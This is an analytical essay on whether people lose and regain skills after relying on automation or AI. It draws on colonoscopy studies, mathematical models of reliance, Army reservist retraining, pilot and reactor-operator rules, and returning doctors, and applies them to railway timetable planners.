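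The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, published with the study in October 2025, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. It notes that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI system and that none of the doctors were beginners. It attributes the Polish drop especially to less experienced doctors, which can't be right, because the Polish study included none.

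Neither study included a group of doctors who never worked with AI, so even without it the Japanese doctors might have improved over three years and the Polish doctors might have slipped during a busy winter. Still, the Japanese study makes it unlikely that working with AI half of the time steadily wears away an experienced doctor's skill.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter published in February, draws a darker conclusion from the same Japanese data. Doctors without AI had found more of the large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, and the letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. It reasonably argues that such small p-values rule out chance, but the patients in the two groups may still have differed. Invasive cancers are usually large and hard to miss, so it seems more likely that the rooms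 without AI received more patients with cancer, even though the researchers had matched the groups on the characteristics they recorded.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

In all of these studies the machine was off for a few hours or a day. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that permanently withdrew a program after relying on it for more than a decade. The program handled fixed-asset accounting, which includes working out how much value buildings and machines lose each year. The firm did not discover how much of this work its accountants no longer understood until the program was gone.

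Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Accountants who trusted the program paid less attention to the work, so they lost skill and depended on the program more. Neither they nor their managers noticed, because the program's output still looked fine. The study covers only one firm, so it doesn't establish how common this is. But it is a warning for the railway, which might believe for years that its planners could step in, because nothing would test that belief.

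### Krakauer's model of competence and reliance

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, has modeled a circle of this kind mathematically. He cites Casner and colleagues as evidence that pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and so prefer the automation. But Casner's team did not measure confidence. They asked pilots how often they switched the automation off, and found no significant link between the answers and errors on arrivals and approaches. The accounting firm is therefore a better example of the circle.

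His model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Competence, c, is how well a person performs with the tool taken away. Reliance, x, is the share of the steps in a task that she hands to the tool. A third number, a, is the tool's availability, from 0 (never there) to 1 (always there). The two equations are

rate of change of c = r(1 − x)(m − c) − μxc

rate of change of x = βas(1 − x) − (α(1 − a) + ε)x

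In the first equation, the planner learns from the steps she does herself (1 − x), but more slowly as she approaches a ceiling m. She forgets in proportion to the steps she hands over (x). The learning rate r is 1 and the forgetting rate μ is 1.2.

In the second, she hands over more when the tool is available and when she is tempted (s), and less when the tool is missing. Krakauer sets β at 3, α at 1 and ε at 0.1. Temptation depends on her competence:

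s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(12(c − 0.5)))

A planner with a competence of 0.9 is hardly inclined to ask for help, with a temptation below 0.01. At a competence of 0.5, temptation is 0.5, and at 0.1 it is 0.99. Temptation rises sharply as competence falls through a narrow range, and this creates the circle.

#### Two stable states

Suppose the tool is available 60% of the time and its ceiling is 1. Both equations then balance at three points:

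| | Competence | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Competent state | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Tipping point | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Dependent state | 0.19 | 0.78 |

In the dependent state, for example, the planner learns at 0.22 × 0.81 = 0.18 and forgets at 1.2 × 0.78 × 0.19 = 0.18, so her competence stays constant. The first and last states are stable, since a planner pushed slightly away from either drifts back. The middle state is unstable, because a planner slightly above it does more of the work herself, which improves her skill and lowers her temptation further, while the opposite happens to a planner slightly below it. Two planners with the same tool can therefore end up with very different skills, depending on how skilled they were when they started using it.

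As the tool becomes more available, the tipping point rises towards the competent state. At an availability of 0.87 the two meet and disappear, and even an excellent planner's competence falls to about 0.07. If the railway then cuts availability back to 0.8, she doesn't recover, because the dependent state also exists at that level. She recovers only when availability falls below 0.38, where the dependent state disappears. Engineers call this delayed return hysteresis.

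#### Where the thresholds come from

Krakauer chose the values behind 0.87 and 0.38 and did not fit them to data. The thresholds depend heavily on how fast people forget relative to how fast they learn. Solving his equations again with other ratios, and everything else unchanged, gives these thresholds:

| Forgetting rate ÷ learning rate | Experts collapse above | Dependent users recover below |
|---|---|---|
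| 0.4 | never | 0.67 |
| 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 1.2 (Krakauer's value) | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.23 |

If the ratio is below about 0.45, an expert keeps her skill even when the tool is always available. Nobody has measured the ratio for any profession, and Krakauer acknowledges that no study has measured all of these quantities together.

He estimated how fast people forget by fitting a curve to the trend that Arthur and colleagues reported in 1998, and got half-lives of 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. If learning speed stays the same, lengthening the half-life from 48 to 106 days lowers the ratio from 1.2 to 0.54 and raises the collapse threshold from 0.87 to 0.98.

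The half-lives are doubtful. Krakauer's curve levels off, so each half-life is the time it takes to reach half of the eventual loss. A half-life of 48 days implies that only about 10% of that loss occurs in the first week, but in the 1998 table about 80% of it did.

In the equations, skill also keeps falling towards zero. A planner who handed all her work to the machine and forgot with a half-life of 48 days would have half a per cent of her competence left after a year. Yet most of Casner and colleagues' pilots could still do most of the task of navigating by beacon, though none of them practised it.

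#### What happens when the tool goes

Doctors in the Polish centres had AI for 53% of their examinations in the second period, and doctors in Japan had it for about half. In the model, an expert who has AI available that often stays at a competence of 0.99. The Japanese results fit this, but the Polish drop does not if it was a real loss of skill.

The lower threshold of 0.38 matters only to a railway that keeps its AI system but uses it less. If the railway switches the system off entirely, availability is zero, so temptation has no effect and reliance fades. Competence then always returns if the ceiling is high. Krakauer's loop is therefore a reason to doubt half-measures, such as one day a week without AI for planners who are already dependent, but not a reason to doubt that planners can recover after a full withdrawal.

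The model predicts too slow a recovery, though. If a dependent planner at 0.07 and a newcomer at zero both do every step themselves until they reach 0.9, the planner needs ln(0.93 ÷ 0.1) = 2.23 units of time and the newcomer ln(1 ÷ 0.1) = 2.30, so the planner saves 3%. Swift's savings in typing were around 78%, and the men in Montana saved 54% after about 15 years. Krakauer appeals to the Bjorks' storage strength to explain how a lost skill can come back, but his equations contain only one kind of competence and nothing that survives its loss.

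Opaque tools raise another difficulty. Krakauer sets the ceiling m to the share of the tool's workings that a user can reconstruct in her head, which is 0.25 for satellite navigation. Suppose an expert with a competence of 0.9 does all the work by hand. The first equation gives a change of 0.25 − 0.9 = −0.65, so practice would make her worse. Krakauer avoids this by never letting anyone start above the ceiling, but then he has assumed his conclusion that opaque tools ruin even experts. His model covers only people who always work with tools, so it leaves out a planner who learned to draw up timetables before AI arrived.

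Krakauer proposes an experiment to test the loop. Researchers would gradually make a tool more available to a group of people until their competence collapsed, then gradually make it less available to the same people and record the level of availability at which their competence returned. Nobody has done this. Because skills may take months to fade, each step could take months.

### How far the fitted rates disagree

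Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a similar model at Kyungpook National University in South Korea and fitted its forgetting rate to four published results. Their formula is

rate = −ln(1 − loss) ÷ time

For the Polish doctors, −ln(1 − 0.21) ÷ 12 gives a rate of 0.02 a week. Each half-life in the last column is ln(2) divided by the corresponding rate.

| Group | Loss used for the fit | Fitted rate | Half-life |
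|---|---|---|---|
| Students who had used GPT-4 | 17% after four sessions | 0.047 a session | 15 sessions |
| Polish doctors | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.02 a week | 35 weeks |
| Users of satellite navigation | 30% after 36 months | 0.01 a month | 6 years |
| Airline pilots | 38% after 240 months | 0.002 a month | 29 years |

Each rate comes from a single number, so the curve must pass through it. Park, Kim and Han acknowledge that such fits test nothing. They report that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but they compare a rate per session with a rate per month. In the same units, the doctors' rate is more than 40 times the pilots'.

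The 38% for pilots is the share who failed Casner and colleagues' test of the heading after an abandoned landing. Park, Kim and Han treat this as a 38% loss of skill, assuming that nearly all of the pilots could once do the task. But a pilot who narrowly fails still has some skill, and one who passes may have lost some. The estimated half-life also depends on the task chosen. Using the 44% who misjudged where to abandon the landing would give a half-life of 24 years, and using the 6% who failed to tune a beacon would give one of over 200 years.

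They attribute the slow rate to flying being a motor skill, but the failures they used to fit that rate were in keeping track of the aircraft, which Casner and colleagues found to be the most fragile part of flying. A planner using the table could therefore choose a half-life anywhere from 35 weeks, based on doctors who may not have lost any skill, to several decades, based on pilots whom nobody had tested beforehand.

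#### A second threshold

Park, Kim and Han also find a collapse, when the AI system's capability relative to a human expert is about 0.85. This does not confirm Krakauer's figure of 0.87, which measures how often the tool is available. Park, Kim and Han write that the 0.85 threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

The two models disagree about how much regular practice helps. If AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, an expert in Krakauer's model keeps a competence of about 0.97. In simulations by Park, Kim and Han, with an AI system at 0.9 of expert level, average capability settles at 0.35. That is 2.7 times the 0.127 they get when AI never fails, but still far below expert level. Requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI raises capability by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31.

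#### Centuries to recover

Their most alarming claim is that a society which delegates a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to get it back. It rests on this equation for capability H, where D is the share of work people delegate:

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Learning here is proportional to what a person can already do, plus a small allowance ε of 0.01 for starting from nothing. Someone with no skill left therefore improves very slowly at first. Park, Kim and Han put the time from zero to half of full capability, with AI gone, at about 2,000 units. That figure seems to assume that people keep learning at their initial crawl. In the equation they speed up as they improve, and with α = 0.05 the time is

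ln((0.51 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 0.01) ÷ (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 units

Recovery takes 92 units of time in this model, which is less than two years if a unit is a week and less than eight if it is a month. A newcomer also starts from zero and needs the same 92 units, so if recovery took centuries, nobody could have learned to plan timetables.

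## How reservists, pilots and plant operators were brought back

In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, the US Army recalled about 20,000 people from the Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of former soldiers it can still order back to duty. These reservists have no unit, and most don't train. GAO's *Individual Ready Reserve* (1990), an audit for Congress, found that most of the Army's pool had received no mobilisation training in 1987 or 1988.

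The Army had never before recalled its Individual Ready Reserve involuntarily. O'Connor (1992), in *Mobilization of the Army's Individual Ready Reserve*, describes the wider call-up as the largest of US reserve forces since the Second World War. The Army's recall is the closest recorded case to a railway asking its former planners to come back, except that the Army could order people to return. Even so, its training records list only 17,306 who reported, about six in seven of those called.

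### Soldiers less than a year away

The Army recalled only people who had left a unit in the previous 12 months, because it assumed they would need the least training. Robert Wisher and his colleagues at the Army Research Institute gathered test scores for 6,390 of them. Evans (1992) summarises their findings in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*.

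Written tests showed that soldiers lost job knowledge mostly within the first six months away, while their skill with weapons declined mostly after ten months. Nobody had been away for much more than a year, so the evidence for the later decline covers only a couple of months and can't show where it stopped.

A soldier's last score on the Army's test of job skills, taken while he was serving, best predicted what he still knew. A general aptitude test predicted written scores well but weapons scores not at all. Soldiers in infantry, maintenance and supply had lost less than tank crews and combat engineers (who build bridges and lay mines). People who had come straight from active duty had lost less than the others. Soldiers were also good judges of how much they had forgotten, so a railway with no old test scores on file could start by asking its former planners how much they think they have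 forgotten.

#### One company of infantrymen

Evans followed a company of 241 light infantrymen through ten days of refresher training. On the fifth morning they fired a light machine gun at targets ten metres away. They averaged 26 hits out of a possible 39, and 89% reached the standard of 23. Recruits in initial training had recently averaged just under 22.

The next morning they zeroed their rifles, adjusting the sights until the shots landed close together in the right place. 88% did this within the 18 rounds the standard allowed. Everyone eventually succeeded, though one man needed 40 rounds. Evans describes them as far better at this than recruits.

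The men had already trained for several days when they fired, so these scores don't show what they could have done on arrival. The machine-gun test was also too easy to separate them, since men who had previously qualified on the weapon did no better than men who hadn't. But the former soldiers were still ahead of recruits. Time in the reserve made no general difference to a man's results, which is unsurprising when everyone had left so recently.

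The recalled reservists did worst on the fitness test, which they took at five in the morning on the first day, in near-freezing weather and after about four hours' sleep. Only 51% of those who attempted all three events passed them all. Several men admitted aiming for exactly the minimum score, and those who resented the recall averaged 185 points, against 204 for the rest. Attitude made no difference on the other tests. Poor results on the first day can therefore reflect unwillingness as well as skill decay, and a railway that recalls reluctant retirees may underestimate what they remember.

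### Combat engineers up to ten years away

A mobilisation exercise held two years after the 1991 recall shows what happens after several years away, which the recall itself can't. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) covers 76 combat engineers who volunteered for the exercise at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri. They had left active duty between seven months and more than ten years earlier. Half had served at least one full tour. The other half were National Guard and reserve soldiers whose only active duty had been three to nine months of initial training.

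The refresher course ran for five days, from 4:30 a.m. to 10 p.m. The first two days covered fitness, rifle shooting and general soldiering, and the other three covered 18 engineering tasks, such as tying knots, assembling a bridge, priming explosives and laying mines.

Before each task, instructors asked whether any of the engineers thought he could already do it. Very few volunteered, and those who did usually failed. By that measure, the engineers had lost almost all their skill at complete procedures. Everyone else watched a demonstration, practised briefly and took the test at once. Those who had served a full tour then did 85% of the tasks without error or help, and those with only initial training did 81%. With prompting from an instructor, the two groups passed 97% and 94%.

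#### What the written test adds

Wisher and colleagues also gave the engineers a written test of job knowledge before and after the course, with different questions each time and a pass mark of 70%. The share who passed rose from 38% to 63%. Results differed sharply by experience and general aptitude test score.

| Engineers | Passed before the course | Passed after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude (18) | 78% | 100% |
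| Full tour, lower aptitude (18) | 44% | 50% |
| Initial training only, higher aptitude (12) | 25% | 83% |
| Initial training only, lower aptitude (22) | 9% | 36% |

Aptitude mattered more than it had in the gunners' tests of the 1980s, where aptitude scores rarely predicted results. Among men with only initial training, those with lower aptitude needed more than twice as many prompts as those with higher aptitude on the tasks where they needed help. Among men who had served a full tour, the two aptitude groups did not differ significantly in how many practical tasks they completed without error, so experience seems to have made up for lower aptitude on those tasks.

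More than a third of the engineers could pass nearly every practical test and still fail the written one. Wisher and colleagues suspect that some of them were copying the instructor from short-term memory and would soon need the lesson again. Their evidence is that men who needed more prompting scored lower on the written test afterwards. The correlation between error-free tasks and written scores was modest (0.31), and nobody retested the engineers a month later, which would have settled the question.

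The course restored only what it covered. Scores on questions about the trained engineering tasks rose from 62% to 74%, while scores on untrained topics stayed at 48%. Similarly, a smaller group of carpenters and masons outscored serving soldiers after the course on the topics they had practised (64% against 58%) but scored lower on basic carpentry, which they hadn't practised (58% against 62%). A week of training on train conflicts is therefore unlikely to restore what a railway planner once knew about crew rosters.

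#### Whether time away mattered

Wisher and colleagues conclude that time since service was the least important of their three predictors. They recommend that the Army choose whom to recall first by whether they served a full tour, then by aptitude, and then by time away, with the limit on time away set at about 36 months instead of 12.

Their data are better evidence for the ranking than for the idea that time hardly matters. The table shows the share of practical tests the engineers passed without error or help.

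| Engineers | Away up to 2 years | Away 2 to 4 years | Away over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Full tour, lower aptitude | 83% | 89% | 77% |
| Initial training only, higher aptitude | 98% | 90% | 87% |
| Initial training only, lower aptitude | 81% | 83% | 68% |

In every row, the men who had been away longest did between two and 13 points worse than those who had been away for the shortest time. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each cell holds only five or six men on average, so only a very large effect could have reached significance. The written test results also suggest that time away mattered. When Wisher and colleagues entered months away as a number instead of sorting people into three bands, it significantly predicted scores after the course.

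The time away is also uncertain for half of the sample. Wisher and colleagues counted from the end of active duty, but the men with only initial training had belonged to National Guard or reserve units. Nobody knew how long they had kept drilling there, so a man recorded as eight years away might have laid a practice mine the previous summer.

Even so, the losses between two years and more than four look small. In 1991 most of the loss in job knowledge came within the first six months, and in 1993 even the most recent leaver had been away for seven months. Together, the two results fit a steep early drop followed by a long, gentle decline, roughly the pattern Bahrick found for school Spanish. They don't fit a steady decline that erases the whole gain from training in 15 months. The comparison is loose because the soldiers and the tests were different.

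#### How much original learning survived

The exercise included no newcomers for comparison, so it is unknown how much the engineers' earlier training helped them relearn. Untrained recruits might also have passed most of the practical tests after the same five-day course, since everyone took each test straight after the demonstration.

The written test allows a partial comparison, because 597 serving engineers had taken an earlier version at the end of initial training and again at the end of their first tour. Men with higher aptitude and a full tour came back knowing about as much as similar soldiers did at the end of their first tour, and after the five-day course they knew more. Men with only initial training came back well below the level at which recruits finish that training. After the course, those with higher aptitude had caught up with soldiers who had completed a tour, and the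 others were back to the level of recruits finishing initial training. In both cases, five days restored knowledge that had originally taken months to acquire, though only on the topics the course covered.

The Army's own plans in 1992 were more cautious, with about two weeks of training for people who had been away for up to 12 or 18 months and about four weeks for most of the rest. People moving to a different specialty would take the standard course for recruits, which can last several months. Wisher and colleagues point out that planners had assumed that retraining time grows with time away, and that there was little evidence either way.

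Congress has directed the armed forces to hold another mass mobilisation exercise, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. If the organisers include people who have been away for ten or 20 years, and put some newcomers through the same course, they could measure what the 1993 exercise missed.

### Pilots who had stopped or cut down

The evidence on pilots is older, and most of it comes second-hand from Gawron. Seltzer and McBrayer (1971) found that commercial pilots did steadily worse on a test flight until about five and a half years after they had qualified. Bringing them back to standard took 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air. Private pilots, who normally have less experience, needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

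US rules require at least 40 hours of flying for a private licence, so the private pilots' refresher was about 6% of the minimum. That would be a saving of 94% in flying time, higher than Swift's in typing. But the measure was years since qualifying, not years since last flying, and some of these pilots may have flown every month. The figure is therefore better evidence that bad habits and forgotten rules can be corrected quickly than that a pilot can return after five years without flying.

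Wilson (1973) asked 15 naval aviators to make three simulated landings on an aircraft carrier. Some were flying regularly, some had not flown for a year and some had not flown for two. Those who had been away for a year did slightly worse than the current pilots, and those who had been away for two years did no worse than the one-year group. Aviators with more than 1,100 flying hours tended to do better. The results show another early drop followed by a plateau, but with so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between one and two years away.

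#### What flying hours protect

An experienced pilot may stay safe after a break because she started well above the standard, not because she forgets more slowly. In a 1976 review of research on flying skills, Prophet concluded that how much skill people lose depends mainly on how long they have been away and hardly at all on how good they were.

Suppose the railway's pass mark is 80, and two planners forget equally fast, each losing 12 points in their first year away. The one who left with a score of 95 now scores 83 and can start work, while the one who left with 85 scores 73 and needs retraining.

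Results differ between studies. In a simulation of space missions by Youngling and colleagues (1968), crews who had practised 60 times lost twice as much skill as crews who had practised 120 times. If that holds for working professionals, long experience both raises their skill level when they stop practising and slows the loss afterwards.

Flying skills also fade at different rates. Hollister and colleagues (1973) gave private and commercial pilots three test flights. The pilots did best at preparing the aircraft and taking off, which they did on every trip, and worst at recovering from stalls and flying on instruments, which they rarely practised. Unlike the soldiers' estimates in 1991, the pilots' estimates of their own skill did not predict their results. The soldiers knew they had been away, but a pilot who flies every other weekend has little reason to notice that she has forgotten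 how to handle a stall.

#### The rules on recent experience

Under US aviation rules, a pilot may carry passengers only if she has made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days. To fly on instruments in cloud, she must have made six instrument approaches and completed some other exercises in the past six months. If she falls behind on the instrument requirements, she has another six months to catch up by practising. After that, she must pass a proficiency check.

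For a private pilot, the minimum retraining then stops growing. Her licence never expires, and after 20 years without flying she needs only the same review that every pilot takes every two years, with at least an hour of instruction on the ground and an hour in the air. The instructor decides how much more she needs and signs off only when satisfied, so the actual retraining may take much longer.

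#### Keeping pilots current or retraining them

In the 1960s the US armed forces tried to keep pilots with desk jobs in practice by having them fly a little each month, called proficiency flying. Caines and Dainoff (1967) compared these pilots with others who flew as their main duty. The desk pilots had more weaknesses in everything from take-off to navigation, and most of all in tasks where they had to take in a lot of information while moving the controls. Desk pilots who had been on proficiency flying for two years or more were worse than those who had been on it for less time.

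Wright (1973) surveyed Army aviators and concluded that excusing them from flying altogether and retraining them when needed would be cheaper and give the Army better pilots. Both studies suggest that having a railway's planners do a few days of manual timetabling a year to preserve their skill may cost more than it is worth if managers could schedule a refresher course instead.

That conclusion depends on having time to retrain. It also rests on opinions, because Wright measured neither skill nor actual cost. Caines and Dainoff had no group that had stopped flying, so the desk pilots might have been even worse without their monthly hours.

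### Reactor operators

In the United States, a control-room operator at a nuclear power station keeps an active licence by working at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who works fewer must spend 40 hours on shift under a qualified colleague, including a full tour of the plant, before working without supervision again.

Operators with inactive licences can return through a 40-hour route, while the original training usually takes between 18 months and two years. To be eligible, they must have kept up the regular requalification training, which includes an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. Because they have kept practising, the short route doesn't show that operators' skills last without practice. The 40 hours mainly let them catch up with the current state of the plant.

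A plant operator who leaves the company loses her licence and must apply for a new one to return. The regulator may excuse her from the examination if she has worked extensively at a comparable plant in the past two years.

The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in May 2022. Its new owner had bought it to dismantle it but later decided to restart it, and the plant returned to operating status in August 2025. By then, former operators who hadn't worked in another control room were past the two-year limit. Legally, they would have been in much the same position as newcomers, however much they remembered. A railway regulator could likewise require returning planners to get a new licence, and the reopening date would then depend on how long licensing took.

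### Refresher time compared with original training

The table compares these refreshers with the original training. The infantry figure assumes that recruits trained for about three months, and the operators' figure assumes full-time training of at least 18 months.

| Group | Time away | Refresher | Share of original training | Still below standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantrymen, 1991 | Up to a year | 10 days | About 11% | 11–12% in two weapons tests |
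| Combat engineers, 1993 | 7 months to over 10 years | 5 days | 2–6% | 37% on the written test, 3–6% of practical tests |
| Army plan, recent leavers | Up to 18 months | 2 weeks | 5–15% | Plan only |
| Army plan, earlier leavers | Over 18 months | 4 weeks | 10–31% | Plan only |
| Private pilots, 1971 | Unknown | 2.5 flying hours | About 6% of the legal minimum | Not given |
| Reactor operators, inactive licence | A quarter or more, still in training | 40 hours | About 1% | Not given |

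The infantrymen's results suggest that well-learned skills last, though only for a year. Written scores from the same recall to duty suggest that unused knowledge fades within months, and differences between branches suggest that decay depends on the task.

The engineers' results fit both of the first two views. Almost none could do a whole procedure on the first day, as the meta-analyses would predict, and nearly all could after a short lesson, as the relearning research would predict. Wilson's aviators support the lasting-skill view, while the pilots who could take off but not handle a stall support the task-based view. The Army's plans and the operators' 40 hours are rules, so they are not evidence for any of the three views.

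These shares are probably too low for a planner. The engineers relearned 18 of the 31 tasks on the Army's full list, all beginner-level tasks with fixed steps. Wisher and colleagues warn against applying their results to other kinds of skill. None of these refreshers had to restore the judgement a planner needs to weigh one late train against another across a whole network.

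## How doctors and nurses return to practice after years away

A doctor who returns to practice has to recover judgement, such as the ability to tell which of several illnesses fits a patient's symptoms and when a mild complaint needs urgent treatment. Some regulators require an assessment before doctors see patients again, so there are records of what returning doctors can still do.

### How a US doctor gets back to work

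Each US state has at least one medical board that licenses doctors and decides whether those who have been away may practise again. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises these boards, and its current guidance is *Reentry to Practice* (2025). Boards generally expect doctors who have been away from patients for more than two years to go through a reentry process. The two-year limit is based on the experience of boards and assessors rather than on measurements of skill decay, and FSMB acknowledges that research has advanced little since its first policy in 2012. When the American Medical Association surveyed boards around 2010, their limits ranged from one year to five.

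The board decides case by case whether a doctor who has passed the limit must take a course. It considers how long she practised before leaving, whether she taught or reviewed patients' records while away, whether she kept up her professional education, and whether she intends to perform procedures. If she wants to work in a different field, she needs retraining instead of reentry. An obstetrician who wants to become a family doctor, for example, would probably need a new residency, the years of supervised hospital work that follow medical school.

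Drexel University lists the stages that the Federation of State Medical Boards and other bodies recommend: an assessment to find gaps in the doctor's knowledge and skills, refresher education, a period of work under an experienced doctor, and a second assessment. The process varies by state. In Massachusetts, a doctor who has been away from practice for 24 months in a row must show that she is competent. If she can't, the board may require a reentry plan, and her supervisor reports to the board every month until she completes it.

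Ideally, FSMB wants the supervisor to have practised in the same field for the previous five years, with specialty certification and no disciplinary record in that time. It warns that boards may struggle to find such people. A railway that had left all its timetabling to AI for ten years would have nobody with that recent practice. It would have to borrow planners from another railway or let the returning planners check each other's work.

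Licensing and insurance rules can delay a doctor's return even when her skills are good. She may need to treat patients to show that she is competent, but she can't treat them without a licence, and some states don't offer a training licence for this purpose. In many states she also can't buy liability insurance without a licence, and no hospital will let her work there without both.

Much of the cost falls on the doctor. FSMB describes reentry programmes as costly "of necessity" because assessing and supporting one person takes so much time. It points boards to state vocational rehabilitation services, which are legally required to help with the cost and often can. It also allows supervisors to be paid, which can add to the cost.

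### What assessors found

The Center for Personalized Education for Physicians (CPEP) is a non-profit that assesses doctors and plans their further training. It now runs the *Enhanced Reentry to Clinical Practice Program* for clinicians who have been away for ten years or more, and the *Streamlined Reentry Program* for family doctors who have been away for less time.

*Physicians Reentering Clinical Practice* (2011) reports on 62 doctors whom CPEP had assessed since 2003. On average they were 54 years old and had been away for 8.1 years (range 18 months to 23 years). All had left voluntarily and planned to return to their old field. Each had two or three 90-minute interviews with certified specialists in that field, and most also saw three simulated patients. They wrote up patient records and took a brief test of mental function. Reviewers then rated each doctor from 1 to 4.

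| Rating | What the doctor needed | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing before returning to independent practice | 15 (24%) |
| 2 | Some structured education, such as focused study or review of her cases | 22 (35%) |
| 3 | More intensive education, starting in a supervised post | 21 (34%) |
| 4 | Training in a residency | 4 (6%) |

Three-quarters of the doctors needed some training, but only four needed to go back to a residency. In Tatel's analysis, movement skills lost all their gains in accuracy after about 15 months. If medical judgement faded that fast, the reviewers would have given far more than four doctors the lowest rating.

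The ratings don't show how much of each shortfall came from the time away, because CPEP did not give practising doctors the same assessment for comparison. Some of them would surely have fallen short of a 1 too. The ratings also don't measure how the returning doctors would have performed on their first day back, because CPEP encouraged them to prepare and let each decide how much.

#### Whether more years away meant worse results

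Doctors who had been away longer got worse ratings, and so did older doctors, though both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.04 for each). The doctors who had been away longest also tended to be the oldest, so the researchers didn't try to separate the two effects.

Doctors with long absences also tended to face a stricter test. Ten of the 15 who had been away for more than ten years had three interviews instead of two, compared with four of the other 47. The third interview added 90 minutes of questions, which gave interviewers more chances to find a gap. The study is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of time away than one would conclude from its p-value, although its result agrees with the combat engineers' written tests.

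Doctors who still held an active licence did not do detectably better than those whose licence had lapsed, so a railway shouldn't assume that a former planner with an up-to-date certificate is still competent.

Of the 62 doctors, 22 enrolled in CPEP's education programme. When the study ended, 16 had completed it, three had withdrawn and three were still enrolled. All 16 were seeing patients both during their education and at the end of it. About a quarter of the 62 had an active licence when they enrolled and about two-thirds had one by May 2010, but the researchers didn't know how many of the doctors who never joined the education programme had gone back to work.

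#### Who comes back

These 62 doctors are a tiny and unusual sample. In Arizona, 4.6% of doctors who renewed their licences between 2003 and 2006 had returned to practice in that time, or about 1.5% a year. Applying that rate to all 661,400 employed US doctors gives nearly 10,000 returners a year. If that is roughly right, CPEP saw about one in a thousand of them.

The doctors in the sample could be more or less competent than the average doctor returning to practice. Doctors who suspect they have forgotten a great deal may never apply, which would make the results look too good. But 49 of the 62 enrolled to satisfy a licensing board, and boards that accept certificates of continuing education have no reason to send their easier cases to CPEP, which could make the results look too bad.

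About 27% of the doctors had left because of health problems, including strokes, head injuries and multiple sclerosis. Some of them may have done badly because of illness rather than the years without practice. In an Australian study of 69 nurses returning to practice, 16 had left at least partly because of their own or a relative's health.

Better records could show which way the sample is biased, but 69% of the boards that responded to FSMB's survey collected no data on how many people had left practice and applied to return. A railway would face a different kind of selection, because it might need nearly every former planner it could find, including those who don't want to come back.

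### Surgeons

Patient deaths can be used to test surgeons' skill without relying on an interviewer's opinion. In *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014) used the records of 56,315 heart bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania. For each operation, they knew the number of days since the surgeon had last operated on any hospital inpatient, which averaged two.

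After adjustment for differences between surgeons, hospitals and patients, each additional day since a surgeon's last operation raised a patient's risk of dying in hospital by 0.067 percentage points, or about seven more deaths per 10,000 patients. The average risk was 2.72%.

A surgeon might save easy cases for the first day back, or start with the most urgent ones, and either choice could skew the results. To limit this bias, Hockenberry and Helmchen looked separately at emergency patients, whom surgeons can't easily choose. Among those treated by surgeons who did at least 100 bypasses a year, each extra day away from the operating room raised the risk of dying in hospital by 0.4 percentage points.

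The number of days since a surgeon's last bypass mattered less than the number since their last operation of any kind, and days since the last bypass had no statistically significant effect on deaths in the full sample. Surgeons who had been repairing heart valves seemed to keep most of the skill they needed for a bypass. Similarly, a planner who moved to crew rosters might keep more of her skill than one who left the railway, although the engineers' refresher course on some tasks did not improve their knowledge of others.

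#### Missed complications

Each extra day a surgeon spent away also reduced the cost of a patient's stay by about 0.6%, or $210. Hockenberry and Helmchen conclude that surgeons who had been away missed complications and left them untreated. Clumsier surgery should have raised costs, because operations would have taken longer and needed more tests.

Their reasoning takes two short formulas. Let p be the chance that a patient develops a life-threatening complication, r the share of complications that the surgeon spots and treats successfully, and c the cost of treating one. Then

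risk of death = p(1 − r)

average cost of treating complications = p × r × c

If p is 10%, r is 75% and c is $20,000, the risk of death is 2.5% and the average cost is $1,500 a patient. If r falls to 73% after a few days off, the risk of death rises to 2.7% and the average cost falls to $1,460. Clumsiness would instead raise c.

This evidence is indirect, since nobody watched the surgeons miss anything. But it resembles the airline pilots' trouble keeping track of the flight and the suggestion that the Polish colonoscopy doctors searched less carefully without AI.

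#### From days to years

A hospital can't use the Pennsylvania figures to predict how a surgeon would do after five years away. At 0.067 percentage points a day, the death rate would rise by 24 points in a single year, and more than a quarter of patients would die. An earlier study in Taiwan by Hockenberry, Lien and Chou suggests that the death rate rises more slowly as breaks get longer. Compared with breaks of up to two days, deaths were 11–14% higher after three to 14 days and 22% higher after more than 15. At the Pennsylvania rate of about 2.5% a day, they would already have been 37% higher after 15 days. The studies aren't strictly comparable, because the Taiwanese one counted days since the last bypass.

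Some of the effect may also come from a lack of warm-up, which one morning in the operating theatre would fix. In that case, the finding is very useful for planning a surgeon's week but is weak evidence about skills that have faded over a decade.

#### Trainees who leave for research

Many North American surgeons interrupt their residency for two years or more to do research. *Impact of Research Training on Performance in General Surgery Residency* (Mikhail, Connor and Ahmed, 2022) compared the yearly exam scores of Toronto trainees who did this with the scores of trainees who did not. A written exam tested knowledge and an oral exam tested judgement.

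While trainees were away doing research, their scores stayed level and those of the other trainees rose. The returning trainees' scores stayed level for another year, then rose in the second year back. By the final year of residency, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

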